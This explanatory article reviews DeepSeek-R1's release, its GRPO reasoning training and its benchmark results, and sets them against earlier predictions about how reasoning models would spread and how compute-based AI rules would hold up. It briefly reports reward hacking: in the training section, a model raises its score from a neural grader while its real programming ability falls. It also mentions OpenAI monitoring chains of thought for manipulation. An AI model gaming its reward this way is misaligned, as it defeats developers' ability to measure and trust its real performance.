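# DeepSeek-R1 as a test of predictions about the spread of reasoning models

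## What DeepSeek-R1 was and what was released

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, a large language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, released it on January 20, 2025. On tests of mathematics and competitive programming, it scored about as well as o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had introduced four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download, run and modify R1, whereas OpenAI sold access to o1 without releasing the model.

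In the months before DeepSeek released R1, writers on AI governance predicted how fast reasoning models would spread beyond the first company to build one, who could afford to run them, and whether governments could still control the technology by controlling the computing power used to train it. R1 offered an early chance to check those predictions.

### Basic concepts

*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's paper on the model (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), includes a competition problem as a sample of the training material. The last stage of the problem is to find the positive whole number n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. The answer is 12.

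A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In **pre-training**, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text and not much else. Given the problem about n⁴ + 289, a base model might produce an answer, or it might produce more exercises, because exercises on web pages tend to come in lists.

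**Post-training** is everything the developer does to the base model after that to shape its responses. Developers can give it worked solutions to imitate. They can also have it attempt the problem many times, use a simple program to check which attempts end in 12, and reinforce those. The second method is called reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and it was the main method in R1's post-training.

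The **chain of thought** is the text that the model produces between the question and the answer. In DeepSeek's sample, the model writes the perfect square as m², rewrites the condition as m² − n⁴ = 289, and factors the left side into (m − n²)(m + n²). Since 289 is 17 squared, the factors must be either 1 and 289 or 17 and 17. The pair 17 and 17 would make n zero, so the factors are 1 and 289, which gives n² = 144. Partway through the longer problem, the model writes "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps" and goes back over its derivation before continuing.

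All of this takes **inference compute**, the computing power used to run a finished model rather than train it. The amount grows with the number of tokens the model produces. Printing "12" takes a token or two, while the mathematics samples that DeepSeek assembled for R1's training averaged about 6,100 tokens each.

A model has **open weights** when its developer publishes the parameters for download. Anyone with enough hardware can give the model the n⁴ problem, or any other, without the developer knowing, and can train the model further. With a closed model, users send their questions to the company's servers, and the company can refuse them or withdraw the service.

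### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on September 12, 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, counts o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini as the first reasoning models. OpenAI reported in the accompanying post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation on each question. On the 2024 edition of a hard American school mathematics exam, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the method but did not give enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

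OpenAI also hid the chain of thought and showed users a summary generated by the model instead. The company wanted to monitor the raw chain for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the chain to follow company policy or user preferences, and it did not want to show users an unfiltered chain. It also cited competitive advantage; rivals can train their own models on a chain they can read.

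Ten weeks later, on November 20, DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website. The company said the model performed at the level of o1-preview on two mathematics tests, and it showed users the chain of thought as the model produced it. It also published a chart in which scores rose with the length of the chain, and promised to release open models soon. R1-Lite-Preview had fewer parameters than R1 and a different base model, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

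On December 17, 2024, OpenAI released the full o1 to developers, in the version that DeepSeek would later use for comparison. OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* gives its specifications. On December 20 OpenAI presented o1's successor, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported its results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The developer Simon Willison, who took live notes on the presentation, recorded scores of 75.7% for o3 on a low compute setting and 87.5% on a high one, compared with at most 32% for o1. The public could not use o3 yet, but safety researchers could apply for access through the programme described in OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*.

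On December 26, DeepSeek (2024) released DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model with 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. R1, released 25 days later, was built on V3's base version.

How far DeepSeek was behind OpenAI depends on which OpenAI model is used for comparison. R1 came 130 days after o1-preview and only 34 days after the full o1. DeepSeek had caught up with the models OpenAI was selling, but not necessarily with o3, which OpenAI had shown a month before R1 appeared but did not generally release until April 2025.

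### What DeepSeek published and what it withheld

DeepSeek released eight models on January 20. The main one was R1. R1-Zero was an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning beforehand. It scored well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The other six were small models made by distillation, which here meant training existing models on reasoning text generated by DeepSeek's own models. Four of them started from Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and have 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Two started from Meta's Llama and have 8 and 70 billion.

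The small models mattered because R1 is hard to run. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, reviewed an updated R1 of the same size in May 2025 and noted that it does not fit on a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips at its native precision. The smallest distilled model has less than 1/400 as many parameters as R1.

DeepSeek (2025) released the models under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification, along with a technical paper describing the training method. Its notice added that users were free to train other models on R1's outputs, including outputs they had paid for through DeepSeek's online service. That service opened the same day, at $2.19 per million output tokens. The licence also covered R1's chain of thought, which the model writes as visible text between two markers, whereas OpenAI had decided to hide its models' chains of thought.

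DeepSeek described the release as "fully open-source", but it did not meet the standard applied by academics who study openness. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry, the weights of both R1 and its base model are available, and the architecture is documented in fair detail. For the pre-training data, the index found only a total of 14.8 trillion tokens and a statement that the text was in Chinese and English. It lists the post-training data as undocumented, and the public repository contains no training code. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the index five days after the release, judged DeepSeek's models to be "at best 'open weights'".

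The index's assessment of DeepSeek's post-training data is a little harsh. In the expanded version of their paper, Guo and colleagues gave the number of reinforcement-learning questions in each subject (26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in the sciences, and so on), described where some of them came from, and printed several complete samples. But nobody can train a model on a description of a dataset. People who downloaded R1 could use and alter it, but they could not rebuild it from the beginning or check what text had gone into it. About a week after the release, Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts the model files, started a public project to fill the gap. Its *Open-R1* update listed the training pipeline and the synthetic data as the missing pieces.

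### R1 beside o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with several other models, including the December version of o1 and DeepSeek's V3, which has the same base model as R1 but not the same reasoning training.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (correct answers) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (correct answers) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |

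AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a fifteen-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Every answer is a number, so marking is mechanical. Each question is worth almost 7 percentage points, so R1's lead of 0.6 points is about a tenth of a question, which is negligible. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at the level of a doctoral student, and o1 was clearly ahead on it. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates competitors on a scale like the one used for chess players. R1's rating placed it above 96.3% of human competitors, and o1's placed it above 96.6%. Under the usual chess formula, o1's 32-point lead would make it roughly a 55–45 favourite over R1.

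The comparison has weaknesses. DeepSeek took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports because access to OpenAI's service from mainland China was difficult, so each company tested its own model under its own conditions. DeepSeek averaged R1's results over 64 attempts per question on AIME and GPQA, which removes most of the effect of chance. It also searched its training text for passages that overlapped with test questions and deleted them, but acknowledged that such a search misses paraphrases.

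Outside evidence mostly agrees with the paper, though. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. On January 24, 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting. Artificial Analysis called R1 the first open-weights model to reach second place in its ranking. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability score, and its pages for *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* and *o1* list 139 points for the January R1 and 141 for o1.

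R1 was close to o1 in mathematics and contest programming, but further behind elsewhere. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1 got 30.1% right and o1 got 47.0%. On Aider, a test of code editing, R1 scored 53.3% and o1 scored 61.7%. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

These scores date from early 2025, and newer models have long since passed them. Epoch AI now ranks the January R1 135th of 247 models. The full o1 ranked first of 86 when it came out and is now 124th of 248. The best model on the list scores 173. On SimpleBench, one of the reasoning tests that Epoch AI tracks, R1 scored 31%, and the best score is now 95%.

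### The reaction, and why the release could serve as a test

Financial markets reacted a week after the release. On Monday, January 27, shares of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell just under 17%. The company lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street, according to a wire report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Fortune's *DeepSeek what it means for tech stocks* (2025) also listed steep falls at the chip companies Broadcom and TSMC. By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Investors were reacting to the idea that a strong model could be cheap, but whether DeepSeek's was depends on what its cost figures include.

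Alibaba's Qwen team published an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in 2024, before R1 came out, and DeepSeek used it as a comparison for its distilled models. R1 was the first open reasoning model to be widely used. *Large reasoning models* (2025), a set of slides from the Swiss open-source association CH Open, put downloads of the eight models at 9.1 million over 30 days in spring 2025 and counted about 2,500 derivative models built by others. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), an outside scientist said that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

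That is why the release can serve as a test of predictions about how reasoning models would spread. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, nobody outside the company could download a model of this kind. About four months later, anybody could download R1. It had a published method, scores on the same exams as o1, and weights that outsiders could examine. Anyone who wrote about the future of reasoning models between those dates had seen o1 but not R1.

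## What had been predicted before the release

Before January 20, 2025, most writing on the spread of reasoning models leaned toward one of two predictions. Some writers expected reasoning to spread quickly, because adding it to an existing model would be cheap. Others expected it to stay with a few rich companies and countries, because a model that thinks at length is expensive to run. Both predictions can be partly right, and at least one writer, Lennart Heim, came close to making both.

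Only claims made before R1's release count as predictions. This excludes Toby Ord's Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which covers similar topics but dates from February 13, 2025, 24 days after the release. Two earlier works were finished before OpenAI announced o1, so they discuss AI models in general, and applying them to reasoning models takes some interpretation.

### Falling training costs

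The oldest of the predictions comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, November 2023), which examines who gains when training a model gets cheaper. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy; by 2021, it cost $5. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

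Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips do more arithmetic per dollar and as better algorithms need less arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues write the amount of computation b that an investment i buys as b = f_h(i), and the performance p of the trained model as p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys a better model each year.

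According to the paper, the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years as chips improve. The paper also cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a language model every 10 to 25 months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of training an equivalent model by a factor of 4 to 10 over two years. Mosaic's tenfold saving is at the high end of that range.

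Suppose, for example, that a model's score on a test rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in training efficiency per dollar, and that this efficiency improves tenfold in two years.

| Training budget | Score at the start | Score two years later |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 60 | 70 |
| $10 million | 70 | 80 |
| $100 million | 80 | 90 |

At the start, a score of 80 costs $100 million. Two years later it costs $10 million, and a mid-sized company can train a model that only the richest companies could train before. Pilz and colleagues call this the **access effect**. The company with $100 million now reaches 90, a score that nobody had before, which they call the **performance effect**. Both effects come from the same improvement in efficiency, so the follower reaches the leader's old score but is still 10 points behind. If the leader also raises its budget tenfold, as leading companies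 have tended to do, it reaches 100 and its lead doubles.

It follows that the largest investors should discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else should get them later. Pilz and colleagues wanted governments to watch those investors closely and use the delay to prepare.

They also listed factors that would widen or narrow the gap between leaders and followers. Their basic model assumes that everybody has the same access to better algorithms, but leading companies keep some of theirs secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows when performance nears a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending since then has barely raised that figure. A leader can also publish its model's weights, and then followers don't have to pay for training. In the example, if the $100 million company puts its 80-point model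 online, the $1 million company immediately has an 80-point model too. Pilz and colleagues regard this kind of proliferation, the spread of an ability to more actors, as irreversible.

The argument is hard to disprove as a prediction because it has no timetable. The access effect is consistent with a follower catching up in four months or in four years. The argument also covers only training, since its equations have no term for the cost of running a model. That was a reasonable simplification in 2023, before models wrote thousands of tokens to answer one question.

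### Reasoning added after release

On September 14, 2024, two days after OpenAI released o1-preview, Nesov (2024) argued in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* that open models might be more capable than anyone had measured. He published the post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety.

The best open models at the time, such as the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, were roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, and they did not seem able to do the kind of thinking that would make them dangerous. But Nesov took o1 as proof that post-training could get long, useful chains of thought out of a model at GPT-4's level. If so, an open model that nobody had yet trained to reason had hidden ability, which Nesov called an "overhang", and tests of the released model would understate what others could train it to do.

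How much that matters depends on the cost of the extra training, which Nesov tied to the need for human labelling. Post-training used a mixture of human-labelled data and synthetic data generated by models. Human labelling improves quality, but it is slow and hard to scale up. Nesov thought o1 might have needed a lot of it. In that case, copying o1 would be very complicated unless the datasets became public or OpenAI's chains of thought leaked in large quantities. This obstacle would disappear if chatbots became good enough to do the labelling themselves, and he thought the next generation might be. Then anyone could cheaply add o1-style reasoning to an open model already in circulation.

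AlphaZero, the third item in the post's title, is the extreme case. DeepMind's program became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Nesov used it to show that ability can come from computation alone.

Nesov was worried about timing. He expected Meta to publish a much larger model, Llama 4, in 2025. Testers would examine it before release, but without o1-style reasoning, since nobody outside the leading companies would know how to add that yet. The results would look reassuring, and Meta would publish the weights. A few months later the method would become common knowledge, someone would apply it to Llama 4, and the model would cross the thresholds the testers had been watching for. By then Meta could not take the weights back. In a reply to a commenter, Nesov said that decisions to publish in this period would not be informed, even with outside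 evaluators involved.

Readers raised some good objections. One cited research in the journal *Nature* in which models degenerated after training on too much AI-generated text. That would make human data more valuable over time and undercut the argument. The reply in the thread was that the damage does not seem to occur when developers keep the original data in the mix, and that o1 evidently worked. Another commenter questioned whether o1's method would matter for long, because larger base models might soon reason well with little special training. Even then, the commenter added, developers could pass the ability on to cheaper models by distillation, as DeepSeek later did with its six small models.

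One commenter also repeated a rumour, heard "on good authority", that a technique much like o1's already worked on open models at very low cost and with little human effort, though it was unclear how well.

Later in September, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted Nesov and concluded that anyone with enough computing power might soon be able to add long reasoning to an open model, and that some of those people would want to do harm. The warning depends heavily on how much computing power is enough, which the post did not estimate.

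### Small models and rules based on compute

If abilities do spread in this way, that is a problem for rules that rely on training being large and expensive. Edward Kembery described this problem in a Cambridge master's dissertation submitted in July 2024, two months before o1-preview. The dissertation became public in December as *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024).

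Kembery called the assumptions behind most AI regulation at the time "Big Compute". These were that the most capable models need so much computation that only a few companies can build them, that regulators can roughly predict a model's abilities from the amount of computation before training is finished, and that this computation is hard to hide because it happens in large buildings full of chips. Training-compute thresholds rest on these assumptions. They apply extra rules to any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Both the EU's AI Act and the American executive order on AI then in force used such thresholds.

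Big Compute also rests on the assumption that, if a model costs billions of dollars to train, giving away its weights and training details would be "financial suicide", as Kembery put it, or at least a great help to competitors. On that view, regulators could expect companies to keep their best models to themselves.

Kembery expected these assumptions to weaken as models became smaller, easier to hide, easier to augment, less dependent on central data centres, and more often open. To support the expectation of smaller models, the dissertation cites Pilz and colleagues on the access effect, along with two newer estimates. In one, the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months on average, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. In the other, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the cost of training to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold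 in five years. Kembery estimated that, at that rate, matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029.

The two figures agree fairly well. Doubling every 8.4 months multiplies efficiency by about 140 in five years. If chips also double in value for money every two years, they contribute another factor of nearly 6, for a total of about 800.

The compute threshold would be weakened most, because a capable model trained with less computation than the threshold would escape the extra rules. Kembery noted that in the EU, the developers of such a model would mostly decide for themselves whether it was safe to release. Supporters of thresholds reply that governments can adjust them over time. Kembery answered that nobody had worked out what evidence or procedure governments would use to do so.

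Kembery was cautious about timing because progress in shrinking models might hit a ceiling, and it was unclear whether better frontier models would make small ones easier to build or just less profitable. The prediction also has separable parts, since a model can be open without being small. If an open model needs a rack of expensive servers, people can copy it freely but still need somewhere to run it, so some controls remain effective.

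### The price of thinking longer

Writers who expected reasoning models to stay concentrated started from that need for hardware. An early version of their argument appeared in the September 19 newsletter of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a week after o1-preview was released. Based on o1's results, CSET (2024) expected AI companies to keep making huge investments in training and also to face heavy, continuous spending on inference.

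Heim, a co-author of the 2023 paper who was by then at the research organisation RAND, worked out what this might mean for China in a ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. The interview also featured Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry. ChinaTalk released the audio version on December 23, 2024, four weeks before R1. R1-Lite-Preview had been online for a month by then, so Heim and the others could have seen it.

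Heim argued that a model that used to answer a user in one second might now take ten, and during that time the chips working on the answer are not available to anyone else. A company with a fixed number of chips can then serve far fewer people. In his example, a company short of chips could support 1 million users instead of the 10 million it might have supported. Fewer users means less revenue and less data, which leaves the company less able to buy chips for its next model.

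The host, Jordan Schneider, concluded that longer reasoning made the case for American controls on chip exports to China "even stronger", and Heim agreed. Earlier in the conversation, Heim had made the more modest claim that the new approach did not fundamentally challenge the controls, as long as pre-training still mattered and running models still took a lot of computing power. He said the controls would lose their effect if computing power stopped being what mainly determined a model's abilities, but he thought that would take many changes.

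Miller pointed out that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, which is odd if China is short of them. Either the shortage was less serious than people thought or Chinese companies did not want many chips. If the shortage was less serious, the argument from scarcity was weak from the start.

In the same interview, Heim also made a prediction that fits the other camp's view. He thought researchers had already found most of the easy improvements in pre-training, but that test-time compute, another name for inference compute, was new enough that some remained. He expected "academics, DeepSeek, and others" to find new methods there over the next year. He also said that reaching a given ability takes less compute over time, so a task that once took 500 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) might now take 100. He named DeepSeek and gave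 a deadline, but the prediction was not very daring, because DeepSeek had released R1-Lite-Preview a month earlier.

These views are compatible if methods and computing power spread at different speeds. A Chinese company could build a reasoning model but lack the chips to offer it to tens of millions of people.

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, applied the cost argument to misuse in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, dated January 9, 2025. Leicht wrote that most fears about misuse involve people with bad intentions and little money, who would download a free model or trick a chatbot but would not build a data centre. If the best results now required a great deal of computation on each question, these people would have to use one of the few companies with large enough clusters of chips. Those companies work hard to block dangerous requests, and governments can regulate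 them or hold them liable. Leicht therefore thought the shift was "pretty good" for preventing misuse in the short term.

Leicht did not expect the relief to last. He expected costs to fall and the abilities to spread, and he worried that lawmakers would use the quiet period to write broad exemptions for open models into laws meant to last for years. He thought governments might also grow used to monitoring the big clusters and be reluctant to stop. Many countries without large data centres, especially in Europe, had assumed they could let America and China build the models and then run free ones at home. Leicht argued that if running a model well takes a large cluster, a free download is not much use to a country without one.

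Leicht stated that this assumed o3's results were real and that progress from there would be only gradual. He said the essay did not cover a world in which OpenAI produced another jump of the same size by mid-2025.

Ryan Kidd reached a similar view in *Scaling inference*, a LessWrong post written to fill a gap in the curriculum of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The post is from mid-January 2025. Its top comment quotes something Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published in the first days of that month, and describes it as being from "a week ago".

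Kidd considered theft as well as open release. A company can make a smaller model perform like a larger one by letting it think for longer, and a smaller model is easier to steal because there is less data to smuggle out. But the thief would still have to pay to run it, and o3 at its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 for a single ARC-AGI puzzle. A terrorist group that stole such a model would struggle to make much use of it, and among countries, the one with the most chips and electricity would have the advantage. Kidd concluded that fewer actors would be able to use the strongest models at full power, which lowers the risk that a single reckless actor causes a disaster.

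Kidd also estimated in the post that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year, which is the main reason to doubt that this protection would last. At that rate, a puzzle that costs $3,000 to solve would cost $300 after one year, $30 after two and $3 after three. Protection that was real in 2025 would be mostly gone by 2028, unless the strongest models used more computation as fast as it got cheaper.

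In the top comment, the essayist Gwern disputed the focus on running costs and argued that the main use of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor. Each problem that o1 solves, with the dead ends removed, becomes a training example for the next model. The company does the heavy computation internally, and the public eventually gets a small, cheap model that has absorbed the results. Gwern still expected OpenAI to keep its lead, because this kind of training needs huge data centres, and wrote that DeepSeek could "chase their tail lights" but would not get the hardware to compete. Later replies in the thread mention R1, so they cannot count as predictions.

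Gwern and Kidd both expected power to stay concentrated, but they disagreed about why. A cheap, capable small model would count against Kidd's argument but not Gwern's, because Gwern expected such models. Gwern would be wrong only if a company with far fewer chips kept up with the leading companies.

### The two expectations side by side

Pilz and colleagues appear under both expectations, because the access effect and the performance effect point in opposite directions.

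| Expectation | Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning spreads | Pilz and colleagues, November 2023: a given ability gets cheaper to train, so more developers reach it | A developer with a smaller budget matches o1 | Matching o1 stays as expensive as building it was |
| Reasoning spreads | Kembery, July 2024, public in December: small open models escape rules based on compute | Capable open models that fall below the thresholds and run on modest hardware | The most capable models stay large, closed and easy to monitor |
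| Reasoning spreads | Nesov, September 14, 2024: others can cheaply add reasoning to an open model after its release | A large gain on an existing open model with little human labelling | Every successful copy needs large amounts of human-labelled data |
| Reasoning spreads | Heim on ChinaTalk, December 23, 2024: DeepSeek and academics find new test-time methods within a year | Useful new methods from outside the leading American companies | Progress comes only from companies with the most chips |
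| Reasoning stays concentrated | Pilz and colleagues, November 2023: the largest investors reach new abilities first | The biggest spenders keep setting the records | A much smaller developer reaches a new ability first |
| Reasoning stays concentrated | Heim on ChinaTalk, December 23, 2024: long reasoning makes chips more important for serving users | Chinese companies have good models but cannot serve many people | They serve reasoning models widely despite the chip controls |
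| Reasoning stays concentrated | Leicht, January 9, 2025: for now, the best results come only from a few large clusters | People with little money cannot get comparable results from open models | They get them on their own or cheaply rented hardware |
| Reasoning stays concentrated | Kidd in *Scaling inference*, mid-January 2025: few who obtain a strong model can afford to use it fully | Full-strength use stays very expensive | Costs fall quickly, or small versions do nearly as well |
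| Reasoning stays concentrated | Gwern, commenting on *Scaling inference*, mid-January 2025: DeepSeek lacks the hardware to keep up | DeepSeek falls further behind with each generation | DeepSeek keeps pace with far fewer chips |

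## How the reasoning training worked and who could repeat it

Nesov's prediction depends on what it takes to add reasoning to an existing model. DeepSeek added reasoning to the same base model twice, using a simple process for R1-Zero and a longer one for R1. By the end of March 2025, two outside teams had repeated the simple process on a smaller model.

### R1-Zero and GRPO

DeepSeek began the reinforcement learning directly from V3-Base. It used a short template that required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The template did not specify how to reason or for how long.

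Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. A program then scored each answer on whether the result was correct and whether it followed the required format. It checked mathematics by comparing the final number or expression with a reference answer, and programming by running the code on test cases. DeepSeek chose not to have a second neural network grade the reasoning, because over a long training run a model tends to find ways to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking.

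The algorithm that turns the rewards into changes in the weights is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or **GRPO**. It gives each answer an advantage, which measures how well the answer did compared with the other answers to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

For the problem about n⁴ + 289, all 16 attempts might follow the format but only four reach the right answer, 12. If correctness and format are worth one point each, those four score 2 points and the others score 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely.

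A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other attempts are correct. If only one attempt in 16 were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87. But if all 16 were correct, or all 16 were wrong, every reward would equal the mean, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

GRPO also limits how far one update can shift the model's probabilities, and it applies a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

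The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), judges an answer against a prediction made by a second network, the value model. This network is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes up a lot of memory and computation. GRPO does without it by comparing each answer with the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* gives another reason for dropping the value model: the final reward is hard to predict halfway through a long chain of thought, because the model being trained may later discard what it has written so far. GRPO saved resources but was not essential. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO came close to GRPO once the researchers had tuned one of PPO's settings.

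R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length was not part of the reward. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

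The growth in answer length was only partly spontaneous. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. GRPO may also have encouraged long answers. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a long, rambling answer receives only a weak penalty. In the paper's own training runs, this produced an unhealthy growth in length. R1-Zero's scores show that it learned to use the extra length well, but answer length is a poor measure of how much it learned.

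### The full R1 pipeline

R1-Zero was good at mathematics and unpleasant to use. To make a product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and put it through four stages.

The first was a starter dataset of a few thousand examples. DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer varied questions and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more of it using those rewrites as examples, and people checked the results. Training on this dataset made the model far better at following instructions, but its AIME score was well below R1-Zero's.

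The second stage was reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. This stage restored most of the lost reasoning ability. The language reward lowered performance slightly, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate several answers to each of many questions and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Supervised training on the combined set broadened the model's abilities and improved its code editing the most.

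The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long, on a mixture of checkable problems and general requests. Since no program can check whether an essay is helpful, DeepSeek used neural graders for the general requests, but only in the final 400 steps. When the graders were used for longer, the model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming contests fell.

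| Version | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% | 12.2% |
| Dev1 | Starter dataset | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% | 6.7% |
| Dev2 | First reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% | 25.6% |
| Dev3 | 800,000 supervised examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% | 44.8% |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% | 53.3% |

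IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another model to judge answers to open-ended requests. Most of R1's gain over R1-Zero is on these two tests and in code editing. R1 gained only two points on AIME, the mathematics test. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, it scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%, which was level with o1. Someone who wanted only the reasoning, and could accept output that mixed English and Chinese, could have stopped at R1-Zero.

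### What the recipe needed

DeepSeek says the training requires hard questions, a reliable way of checking the answers, and enough computing power. Training R1-Zero took a little over eight days on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. The need to check answers limited the training material considerably. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily verify them, and it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run.

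The list leaves out the base model, which must sometimes answer correctly for training to have anything to reinforce. If a model solves a question once in a hundred tries, only about 15% of its groups of 16 answers will include a correct one.

DeepSeek first tried its reasoning training on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. The training worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek advised other researchers to use large models.

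Another DeepSeek experiment suggests that size was not the whole explanation. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. That is far below R1-Zero, but a real gain for a model of the same size as one that had failed. The most likely explanation is that a small model can benefit from this training if its pre-training included enough mathematics. DeepSeek chose this model because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, before o1 came out, so it could not have learned reasoning from text written by o1.

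DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately added synthetic text to V3-Base's training data, but that some of the web pages in the data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a great deal of mathematics and code. Anyone repeating the reasoning training on a different base model would start with one that had seen different examples of worked reasoning.

### Independent repetitions

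Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a paper on its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month that R1 came out. Moonshot also relied on large-scale reinforcement learning. The timing means that Moonshot discovered the method in parallel with DeepSeek, which is stronger evidence than a repetition of R1 would be that companies other than OpenAI could develop it.

Actual repetitions of the training began with small projects. TinyZero used the method to train small models on a number puzzle, a much easier task than competition mathematics. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project supplied data, including OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection of mathematics problems.

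Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, drew on that collection for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They assembled about 129,000 questions and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They simplified the recipe by rewarding only correct answers and dropping the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. They also used PPO, including its value model, with the setting that DeepSeek had found to work. On AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and a third test, their 32-billion-parameter model beat the one DeepSeek had trained from the same base.

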